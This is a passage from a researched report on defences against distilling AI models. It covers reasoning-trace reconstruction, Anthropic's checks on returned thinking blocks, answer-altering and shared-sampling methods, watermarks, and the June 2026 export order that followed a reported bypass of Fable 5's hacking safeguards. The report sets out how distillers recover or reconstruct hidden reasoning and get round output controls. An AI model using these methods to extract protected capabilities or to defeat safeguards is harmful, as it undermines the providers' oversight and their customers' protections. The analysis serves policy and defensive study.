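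Researchers in excluded countries have few good alternatives to resellers when they need to study or use a closed American model. Zhang and colleagues do not treat this use of resellers as misconduct in itself, but they warn that published results may describe a different model from the one named in the paper. Of the 187 papers they found, 116 had passed peer review. Buyers also have little recourse if a reseller cheats them or disappears, because individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had closed by the time the study was written.

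## Tests of output controls: hidden reasoning, altered answers and watermarks

Account controls only help once a provider has recognised a distiller. Output controls, such as hidden reasoning and watermarks, can apply to every customer because they change the answers. Honest customers usually receive the same changed answers, so a useful test has to measure both how much a control harms them and how much it weakens a student model.

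### Why providers hide reasoning

One reason to hide reasoning traces is that they are very good training material. Muennighoff's team needed only 1,000 of them to improve a student model sharply. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) gives a second reason, which is that a trace may repeat private information or a company's confidential instructions to its model.

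Commercial APIs therefore tend to return the final answer with at most a short summary of the reasoning. The researchers found that the median summary from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini was about 592 tokens long and that the hidden trace was typically about four times as long. The online shop's developer could learn from such a summary that the model had considered several causes of the double charge, but she could not check how it had ruled each one out.

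Anthropic summarises Claude's reasoning by default and lists this as a defence in its August 2026 risk report. According to ai.rud.is, the report counts distillation as successful if the distiller collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the student model really improves at coding, hacking or biology tasks. Muennighoff's collection would be too small to meet that threshold.

### Training on reconstructed reasoning

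Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov tested whether a distiller could manage without the hidden traces. They trained a model to write a detailed trace from a question, its answer and a summary, using examples from open-weight models that show their full reasoning. They then applied this model to 10,000 exchanges with GPT-5.4 mini, which cost $173, and trained two small student models on the reconstructed traces. The table shows the students' percentage scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

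| Training material | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 13.0 | 68.4 |
| Its answers and summaries | 16.4 | 19.8 |
| Its answers and reconstructed traces | 52.4 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1's answers and public traces | 59.6 | 72.2 |

Llama scored 52.4 per cent after training on reconstructed traces and 16.4 per cent after training on answers and summaries. Most of that gap arose because training on answers and summaries made Llama worse. The reconstructed traces raised its score by about 10 points over the untrained model, and DeepSeek-R1's public traces raised it by more. A distiller who wanted to improve Llama's mathematics would therefore have done better to use DeepSeek-R1, which is free, than GPT-5.4 mini.

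That comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, because DeepSeek-R1 is about as good at these problems as GPT-5.4 mini. Distillers have more reason to reconstruct traces when the commercial model is far better than anything they can download. To imitate this, the researchers repeated the test with a weak open model of 1.5 billion parameters as the source of example traces. On questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, Qwen scored 31.6 per cent after training on the reconstructed traces, compared with 19.7 per cent after training on the weak model's own traces. But it had scored 28.3 per cent before any training, so the gain was only about 3 points.

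Withholding the summaries as well made reconstruction less effective. Llama's MATH500 score fell from 52.4 to 47.2 per cent and Qwen's from 76.0 to 71.8 per cent, which left Qwen barely better than before training. But on the entrance exam, Qwen scored 41.6 per cent without summaries, compared with 43.7 per cent with them. Reconstructed traces did not improve either student's programming.

The experiment used two small students and one commercial teacher, with at most 25,000 queries. It shows that answers and summaries contain enough information to make useful training material, but it does not show how much a large student would gain from that material.

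### What further training repairs

Most tests of output controls measure the student model immediately after fine-tuning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that a serious distiller would continue with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek and other developers do when they train their own models. A control that appears to work after fine-tuning may have little effect on the finished model.

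They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama student and an open teacher whose real traces were available for comparison. After fine-tuning, the student trained on reconstructed traces did worse at mathematics than the one trained on real traces. After reinforcement learning, the gap essentially disappeared. The researchers obtained similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. They also applied the method to Gemini Flash 3.6, but had no full traces to compare the reconstructions with.

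Reinforcement learning can close such a gap because the student needs only an occasional success to learn from. Suppose that real traces would teach a student to solve a hard problem 20 per cent of the time, and reconstructed ones only 10 per cent. If each student makes 16 attempts, as DeepSeek's model did, the chances of at least one success are:

Real traces: 1 − 0.8^16 ≈ 97 per cent
Reconstructed traces: 1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 81 per cent

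Both students usually find a correct solution, and training then makes that solution more likely. A student that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would find one only 1.6 per cent of the time. To work against this kind of training, an output control would have to keep the student's success rate close to one in 1,000, which is much harder than lowering its score by a few points.

Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a control is probably ineffective if it leaves enough information to reconstruct an approximate reasoning trace. Their evidence covers only mathematics, and their reinforcement learning tests used student models of at most 3 billion parameters. They did not test the providers' strongest models. Still, Anthropic's August risk report also measured student models without any later reinforcement learning, so it may overestimate how much protection summaries give.

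### Anthropic's check on returned reasoning

In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning traces from models at three providers. A provider that wants to hide reasoning therefore has to secure the traces themselves, even if it cannot stop outsiders from reconstructing the reasoning.

Claude returns its reasoning to API customers in encrypted "thinking blocks". The customer's software cannot read them, but sends them back with the next request so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that distillers commonly change earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal what a block contains. The API now rejects a request if the messages before a block, the tools or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) have changed since Claude produced that block.

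| Model | Accounts created before 31 August 2026 | Accounts created since |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Checked | Checked |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Not checked | Checked |

The rule also covers customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which matters because Anthropic sees little of what they send. Anthropic began with new accounts because it found the most distillation there. Exempting older accounts spares established customers' software, but it also leaves four models open to distillers who hold such accounts.

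On four models (Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5), only the account that received a reasoning block, or a linked account, can now use that block. A distiller whose account is banned can no longer easily reuse its collected blocks from a new account. The restriction also protects ordinary customers, because a stranger who obtains a leaked conversation can no longer extract the private reasoning inside it.

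The change mainly creates extra work for developers. Many programs edit a conversation as it runs, for example to shorten old messages, insert reminders or change the available tools. If the online shop runs a coding agent that summarises the first hour of its work to save tokens, the agent's next request might now fail until the developer changes the program. She can have the affected blocks removed instead, but Claude then has to continue without its earlier reasoning, and Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of tokens it produces. Anthropic offers replacement methods for shortening conversations and changing the available tools, both still in testing. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own applications don't have to do anything.

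The check makes real reasoning traces harder to obtain, but it does not affect reconstruction, which uses only what every customer receives. If reconstructed traces are nearly as useful to a large student model as they were to the small ones, the check will raise distillers' costs without depriving them of much.

### Altering answers to spoil training

A provider could also show customers the full reasoning but word it so that a student learns little from it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). The method changes the probabilities with which the teacher picks its next token, to favour tokens that would harm a student. It gives every possible next token a score:

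Score(token) = log p_teacher(token)/τ + λ × Δ(token)

The first part is the teacher's ordinary score for a token, with τ controlling how random the sampling is. The second part, Δ, estimates how much a student's loss on a chosen test would rise if it trained on that token. The provider uses λ to set the weight of this harm, then converts the combined scores back into probabilities.

Since the provider does not know the distiller's student, it estimates Δ with a small model of its own. It copies this model and slightly changes the copy's weights in the direction that makes it worse at the test. If the worse copy assigns a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would probably make a student worse at the test too. The estimate requires two extra calculations by the small model for each token of the answer.

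Suppose the teacher would continue the checkout repair with "lock" 60 per cent of the time, "transaction" 30 per cent and other words 10 per cent. If τ is 1 and the second part of the score is 1 for "transaction" and 0 for everything else, "transaction" rises to about 54 per cent and "lock" falls to about 40 per cent. The repair can still be correct with either word, but over thousands of choices the text increasingly favours words that would harm a student trained on it.

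In the experiment, the small model was a Qwen and the student a Llama, so the method worked without knowledge of the student's design. The teacher could still solve 70 per cent of the mathematics problems when training on its traces left the student worse than it had been before. Making the teacher's choices more random alone did the same damage to the student only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20 per cent. But the formula has no formal guarantee. It estimates the effect of one small training step on the provider's model, and a real student takes many steps.

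Later reinforcement learning also undid much of the damage. Javaheri and colleagues applied the method at strengths that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 per cent of its original level. At the two lower strengths, a student with 0.5 billion parameters eventually performed almost as well as one trained on unaltered traces. At the highest strength the damage lasted, but the teacher was also nearly useless to customers.

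Other methods alter the text at a different stage. DOGe, published in 2025, trains the teacher's final layer to produce text that is hard to learn from. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites a finished trace before the customer receives it. The rewriting reduced a student model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge to about 10 per cent, close to random guessing. Replacing only 30 tokens had little effect, so the provider may have to change the text considerably.

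Large changes to a reasoning trace are easier to notice and more likely to annoy customers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore proposes changing only a few influential parts and keeping the rest coherent. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) points out that a teacher model's reasoning can become unnatural and hard to use even when its answer is right. Customers who want to learn how to solve a problem or check a solution also need readable steps.

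### Sharing random numbers between accounts

In May 2026, Diao, Gai and colleagues, in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, proposed a method that leaves each customer's answers at their normal quality. It exploits the fact that large distillers use many accounts. The random numbers behind an answer usually differ from one request to the next. Under this method, they depend on the topic of the question and on how many questions the account has already asked about that topic:

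Answer = G(q, ε), where ε depends on the topic i and the account's count n for that topic

G is the model, q is the question and ε stands for the random numbers. If two accounts each ask their third question about fractions, they receive the same random numbers and probably very similar answers. One account never receives the same numbers twice, so a person with a single account gets answers as varied as before. A distiller with 1,000 accounts pays for many nearly identical answers.

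The researchers derive a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between the student's average loss on its training data and its expected loss on new data. For K accounts that each make T requests on a task covering N topics, the limits shrink roughly as follows:

Ordinary answers: 1/√(K × T)
Shared random numbers: 1/√(N × T), plus an error that depends on how similar the questions within each topic are

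If a distiller uses 1,000 accounts on a task with 10 topics, the first part of the limit is about 10 times larger under the new method, because √(1,000/10) = 10. The distiller could compensate by sending more requests from each account, but that would make the accounts easier to detect.

This guarantee assumes that the distiller has far more accounts than topics to ask about, and that similar questions with the same random numbers produce similar answers. The second assumption is doubtful for text, where one different token near the beginning can change everything after it. A distiller that worked out how the provider groups questions could also arrange its requests to avoid the shared numbers. Diao and colleagues think this would be difficult, but their guarantee does not rule it out.

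In their tests, a large Qwen teacher model answered ten versions of each question. The researchers used the same random numbers for questions on the same topic only 70 per cent of the time, to allow for mistakes in grouping. Scores are percentages.

| Test and student | Before training | Ordinary answers | Shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Llama 8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
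| School mathematics, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
| Competition mathematics, Llama 8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| Competition mathematics, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
| Programming, Qwen 7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

The student models kept between 56 and 81 per cent of their gains, so the method made distillation less productive but did not stop it. The students were not then trained with reinforcement learning, which might have closed the gap. The method would also affect some honest groups, such as a university that tests a model through many accounts and would see less variety than the model offers. The researchers recommend giving such customers separate access.

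### Two comparisons of the controls

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, March 2026) compared nine settings of simpler controls. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 10,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on the answers after the controls had changed them. The table shows four of the settings, and its last column gives the accuracy of the answers an ordinary customer would receive.

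| Control | Student's mathematics (%) | Student's programming (%) | Customer's mathematics answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | About 72 |
| 30 per cent of answers made wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | About 60 |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | About 68 |
| Worked steps removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Making 30 per cent of the answers wrong hurt customers far more than it hurt the student model, whose mathematics score fell by about one point. Its conversation score fell a little more, from 8.2 to 7.6 on a ten-point scale. Removing the worked steps was the only control that greatly reduced the student's mathematical ability, and none of the controls had much effect on its programming. Code already contains the solution step by step, so a student can learn from it without a separate explanation.

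The accuracy of 12.6 per cent for customers is surprisingly low, because the final answer should still be correct if the model finishes its work before a program removes the steps. The program may often have removed or damaged the answer too. If so, the student's low score overstates the benefit of hiding the reasoning, because the student also trained on damaged answers.

The student may also have learned little mathematics even without a control. Zhang and colleagues measured 71.2 per cent for the same student on the same benchmark before any training, slightly more than the 67.8 per cent that Jiang reports after distillation. The two studies may have run the test differently, but if the results are comparable, a control had hardly any gain to prevent. Jiang also tested only one pair of related models, with a distiller who did not try to filter out bad answers.

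In October 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues published *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a broader benchmark of six extraction methods and ten defences. They tested the defences against up to three of the methods, each limited to 1,000 queries. The teacher was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 7 billion. The table gives the student's average percentage score on six general tests.

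| How the student learned | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the teacher's answers | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| From answers to specially written and follow-up questions | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| By comparing its own answers with the teacher's | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |

No defence gave substantial protection against all three methods. Antidistillation sampling lowered one student model's score by 3.5 points but slightly raised another's. Trace rewriting was the most consistent, but it lowered each student's score by less than one point, whereas its own paper reported near-random results. Differences this small could be due to chance.

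The defences may also have had little to prevent in this benchmark. In a separate test with Llama models and no defence, students trained directly on answers scored 60.7 per cent after 100 queries and 60.5 per cent after 10,000. Training on a hundred times as many answers did not raise the score, which suggests that broad tests of this kind are poor at measuring what a student learned. The benchmark is good evidence that a defence can fail when the distiller changes its training method, but weaker evidence about how well these defences would protect a specialised skill.

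### Watermarks and fingerprints in the student

A watermark is meant to provide evidence of distillation after it has happened. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest. The division also depends on the preceding tokens, so it changes as the model writes. The provider's model chooses favoured tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A student model trained on enough of this text may inherit the preference, and the provider can look for it in the student's output.

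Suppose that a quarter of all tokens are favoured at each point. In 1,000 tokens of unmarked text, about 250 should be favoured, with a standard deviation of:

√(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 13.7

If a suspected student produces 300, that is about 3.7 standard deviations above the expected number. Without any watermark, a result at least that extreme would occur by chance roughly once in 8,000 tests. This probability, called the p-value, would make the evidence persuasive to a court or a government.

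Diao and colleagues cite 2024 research in which student models inherited a detectable trace even when only a small part of their training text carried a watermark. The researchers called such watermarks "radioactive". In later tests by Liu and colleagues, however, none of three watermarks reliably passed to the students. For students trained directly on answers, the test for the "radioactive" watermark gave a p-value of 0.36 without the watermark and 0.32 with it, so it could not distinguish the two cases.

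A false positive in the same tests is more worrying. One student had trained only on unmarked answers, yet its p-value was about 0.00000003, practically the same as that of the student trained on marked answers. A provider relying on this test would have been almost certain, wrongly, that the first student had trained on marked answers. One possible cause is that the calculation treats every token as separate evidence, even when a model repeats the same phrase. Before using a watermark as evidence against a competitor, a provider would need to try its test on many models that it knows were not trained on marked answers.

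A fingerprint relies on patterns already present in the teacher's answers, so the provider does not need to alter them. Liu and colleagues tested one that counts how often a suspected model gives the same answer as the teacher to 508 multiple-choice questions. They compared three distilled students with four models that had not been distilled from the teacher. The student agreed with the teacher more often than the other model did in only two of the 12 possible pairs, whereas guessing would be right in about six. The comparison was hard because three of the four comparison models came from the teacher's own Qwen family, but a real investigation would face the same difficulty whenever models share training data.

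A distiller may also weaken a watermark by rewording the answers before training. Liu and colleagues tried two automatic ways of rewording, and both made the already faint "radioactive" signal fainter. But the students' average score also fell, from 58.1 per cent to 56.1 with one method and 48.6 with the other. A distiller who tries to remove even an imperfect watermark could therefore end up with a weaker model. Zhang and colleagues add that nobody knows whether a watermark would survive the reconstruction of traces.

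A successful watermark test would show only that the student model had learned from the provider's text, which the student's developer might have collected from public web pages. To show unauthorised distillation, the provider would still have to connect that developer to false accounts or breaches of the provider's terms. The test also comes too late to prevent distillation, because it requires a student model that has already been trained.

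### Changing answers only for suspects

A provider can spare most customers by altering answers only for accounts it suspects. In their September 2026 advisory, the three US agencies told companies to alter responses subtly when they suspect malicious distillation, according to MeriTalk. CyberInsider reports that the agencies set a stricter condition in the detailed advice, where they ask providers to consider this for "high-confidence" activity. The number of honest customers affected would depend largely on which threshold a provider used.

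When a provider closes a distiller's account, the distiller knows it has been noticed and can open another. If the provider subtly worsens its answers instead, the distiller may keep paying for them and training on them. Distillers who know that providers do this also have to check everything they collect, but CyberInsider reports that the campaigns already had quality checks designed to detect altered answers.

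An honest customer is less likely to check the answers. In the earlier example of 10 million accounts, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent flagged 9,975 honest ones. If the provider made 15 per cent of the answers to flagged accounts wrong, as in one setting of Jiang's study, and each sent 26 requests a day, the honest customers would together receive about 39,000 wrong answers a day. That setting lowered the student's mathematics score only from 67.8 to 65.6 per cent in the study.

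The agencies may not have meant false answers, and giving suspects less explanation would do less harm. But a customer who receives a subtly worse fix for her checkout program cannot know that the provider caused it, so she cannot appeal. Resellers spread the harm, because a correctly identified account may also carry requests from unrelated researchers, who might publish results based on the altered answers.

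On this evidence, deliberately wrong answers are hard to justify, since they can hurt honest customers badly and barely affect the student model. Shorter explanations are easier to defend if the provider has strong evidence against an account and tells the customer that its service is restricted, although telling the customer gives up the advantage of secrecy. Javaheri and colleagues see more promise in blocking particular dangerous subjects, as Anthropic did when its safeguards frustrated Zhipu's attempt to learn hacking from Fable. An honest security researcher may run into the same block, but can see the refusal and look for help elsewhere.

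## Limiting who may use a model: the June 2026 export order and vetted release

Identity checks, rate limits and altered answers leave a model on general sale. A government or a developer can go further and bar whole groups from using it. The United States did this for 18 days in June 2026, when it treated access to two Anthropic models as an export.

### Weights as exports

The government had first tried to control models as files. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the "diffusion rule". It required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, and it tightened controls on chips. BIS feared that such models could help people without expert training build chemical or biological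 weapons, or could support powerful cyberattacks.

The rule applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, but not to open-weight models, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would need almost four months to complete that many.

The rule would have done little against extraction. A licence requirement restricts owners who want to install weights in a foreign data centre, but thieves would ignore it, and distillation doesn't involve transferring weights.

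On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found a year later that Commerce had never completed the rescission and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, though many accounts treat the announcement as its end. BIS sent a further rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). By June, the government had a control on weights that it had told its own staff to ignore, and no published control on access to a model.

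Export law is harder to apply to a query than to a file. If Anthropic sent Claude's weights to Toronto, a file would cross the border and the recipient could run the model. If the online shop's developer works in Toronto and asks Claude to repair her checkout program, only her code and the corrected version cross. BIS (2009) advised that a cloud computing provider exports nothing by letting customers run programs on its machines, because it sends them no goods, software or technology. The provider also did not have to ask about their nationality. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended this to people abroad who use software on an American server, but added that technology might still be exported. An answer that explained how to make a controlled component might therefore count as an export, even though the model stayed in the United States.

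In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to let BIS regulate remote access. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS does not currently treat cloud services as exports. The bill's supporters were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American AI chips. In late June FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

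### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software against attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

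The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed only minor flaws. It later tested weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same flaws. If that is right, people blocked from using Fable 5 could still have found these flaws with other models.

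On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to export either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). "Foreign person" covers people inside the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, so the order also barred some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody, including Americans.

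The reported trigger was thus a bypass of cyber safeguards, not distillation. RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that the bypass raised concern in the White House about Chinese access to the model. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China or Russia might obtain the models. These concerns are about what such users would do with the models, and a foreign service could hack with Fable 5 without training anything on its answers.

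On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government knew who would use it.

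Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for releasing models. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

### Whether access is an export

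Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Commerce sends privately to tell a company that certain exports now need a licence. These letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never this broadly.

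He cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave Commerce some factual basis for its fear, but finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person. The order covers even a hospital in Japan, which has no role in Chinese intelligence. Commerce could reply that access sold in Japan may end up in China, and the trade in resold accounts lends that some support. It would still have to explain why it also barred a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's own offices.

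Commerce has to rely on the deemed-export rule to justify restrictions inside the United States, and that rule requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 statement that potential access to a technology is not a release. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights, architecture or code.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things that the government might be trying to control.

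| Target | Fit with export law | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Good, because they are the technology itself | Foreign staff who handle them, but no ordinary customers |
| Dangerous answers | Arguable, if an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Foreign users who ask for such things as attack code |
| Any use of the model | Doubtful, because export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software | Every foreign user |

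He considers the legal framework plausible on its face, or at least more plausible than the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But concern about dangerous answers would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was in dispute.

Distillation might give Commerce another argument, that access to a model amounts to a release because users can train a copy on its answers. A Harvard Law Review essay expects the government to make this argument and responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. A determined engineer can work back from object code to source code, slowly and with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule exempts object code.

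This comparison favours Anthropic, since a distiller never obtains the teacher's weights or design. The government's argument would also cover far too many models. Anthropic says distillers took most of their material from Claude models less capable than Fable. If the risk of distillation were enough to make access an export, American companies would need licences to sell almost any good model abroad.

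Other objections concern the procedure. Just Security objects that private, one-off directives leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick, among other things, whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in the statute he cited, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters need no interagency review. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

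Commerce lifted the controls before any court had settled these questions. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had sued a week earlier, on 23 June, to have the order set aside. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement but did not define what would lead him to do so.

### What the shutdown cost, and what it left untested

The order's immediate effect was to cut off every customer from both models, although it was aimed only at foreigners. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic and asked the government to reverse the order. Many of them presumably wanted the model for their own work, but they were also well placed to judge the danger.

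A company that wanted to obey a nationality rule would have to check everyone whose requests reach the model, not only the account holder. Suppose the online shop runs an agent that sends code to Fable 5 whenever an employee reports a fault. If one employee is a Canadian on a temporary visa, the shop would have to keep her reports away from Fable 5 or send them to a different model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such indirect use, through internal tools and automated agents, could also count as an export.

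Developers would face the same problem with their own staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. Many of these engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover, so the paper overstates the effect when it concludes that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of them. Rozenshtein points out that a ban could still remove some of the people best able to repair a faulty safeguard.

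Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that the order taught foreign customers not to depend on American models. They note that Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as available without borders. Z.ai may have chosen its slogan in response to the order, but it must have built the model earlier. Graylin and Rosenwasser's figures on the popularity of Chinese models are weak evidence about the order because they describe growth since late 2024. The loss of trust is plausible, but 18 days in June is too short a period to measure it.

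The shutdown is even weaker evidence about extraction, because Anthropic closed the models to everyone instead of screening users by nationality, so distillers had no check to evade. The order also left all other Claude models on sale. Anthropic accuses Alibaba and Moonshot of distilling its models between May and July, a period that includes the shutdown. By its account, two of the largest distillers continued with the models still available to them.

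The shutdown also supports Lambert's inference that Fable probably had no effect on Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July. Fable 5 was on general sale for only three days in June and then again from 1 July. If Moonshot did gain much from it, as the White House believes, a short period of access was enough, and a ban imposed after release would come too late.

A lasting nationality rule might make distillation more expensive. The trade in bought identities relies on recruiting people in poorer countries, and such people would no longer pass the check. Suppose an American identity cost $300 instead of $30:

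25,000 accounts × $300 = $7.5 million

Identities for a campaign like the one Anthropic reported in June would then cost $7.5 million instead of $750,000, far more than the model's answers would. That would matter to a small developer. But a distiller could avoid most of the expense by using a stolen API key or setting up an American shell company, while an honest customer in Toronto would have no lawful way around the rule.

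Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. If it collects this data routinely, a second order might not shut out Americans. Foreign customers would still lose access, and Anthropic would hold another set of sensitive personal records.

### Release to approved partners

A developer can also release a model only to users it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to HSF Kramer, the users were a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies, and the US government. The model reportedly found weaknesses in widely used software that human researchers had missed for decades. Vetted release is meant to let defenders fix such weaknesses before attackers have a model that can find them.

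In June, OpenAI similarly released GPT-5.6 first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested the restriction, which OpenAI described as short-term. Axios reports that OpenAI considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

Vetting makes distillation much easier to detect. The detector that raised almost 100,000 false alarms among 10 million accounts would raise about one every two runs among 50 partners, and an employee could check it by calling the partner. The developer also knows what each partner does and has an enforceable contract with it. A distiller could no longer open thousands of accounts and would have to work through a partner or steal access from somebody who has it.

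People can steal access to a restricted model, as the contractors who got into Mythos Preview did. They had access for about two weeks, so keeping the user group small did not guarantee quick detection. An intruder would need far less time than that to collect as many examples as Muennighoff's team used. Every partner adds another company whose security could fail.

The advantage may not last long either, since Zhipu's open-weight model reportedly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits within five months. Five months is useful to a team repairing software, but the scheme did not stop the ability from spreading.

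Defenders outside the group lose the most. Axios reports that the June shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. On 26 June, Commerce let Mythos 5 return for a set of American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other domestic and international Glasswing partners. A British hospital or a small company that maintains open-source software has to wait for a larger organisation to find and report flaws in its software.

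A short list of users also gives a lot of power to whoever draws it up. Large technology companies were among the first to use Mythos Preview, and some of them compete with companies that were left out. Lutnick reserved the right to change the government's list at any time. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, worries that leaving such choices to developers makes them gatekeepers for important technology when their commercial interests may differ from the public's. Published criteria and a right of appeal would answer part of this objection, whether a company or a government chooses the users.

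Anyone may buy Fable 5, but it passes many requests about hacking to a weaker Claude model, while approved users of Mythos 5 face fewer limits. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses. There is better evidence for this arrangement than for a nationality rule, since by Anthropic's account it defeated Zhipu's attempt to extract Fable's hacking skills. It doesn't protect ordinary programming skill, which most of the accused distillers wanted. As of December 2026, Anthropic still offers its strongest model in two versions, now called Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

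The government's scheme for vetting models before release was still voluntary when officials previewed it to developers in August. Open-weight models were exempt, though officials were considering whether to include them, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). Kessler had made clear in July that companies had reason to cooperate, since they now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

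### Keeping a model inside the company

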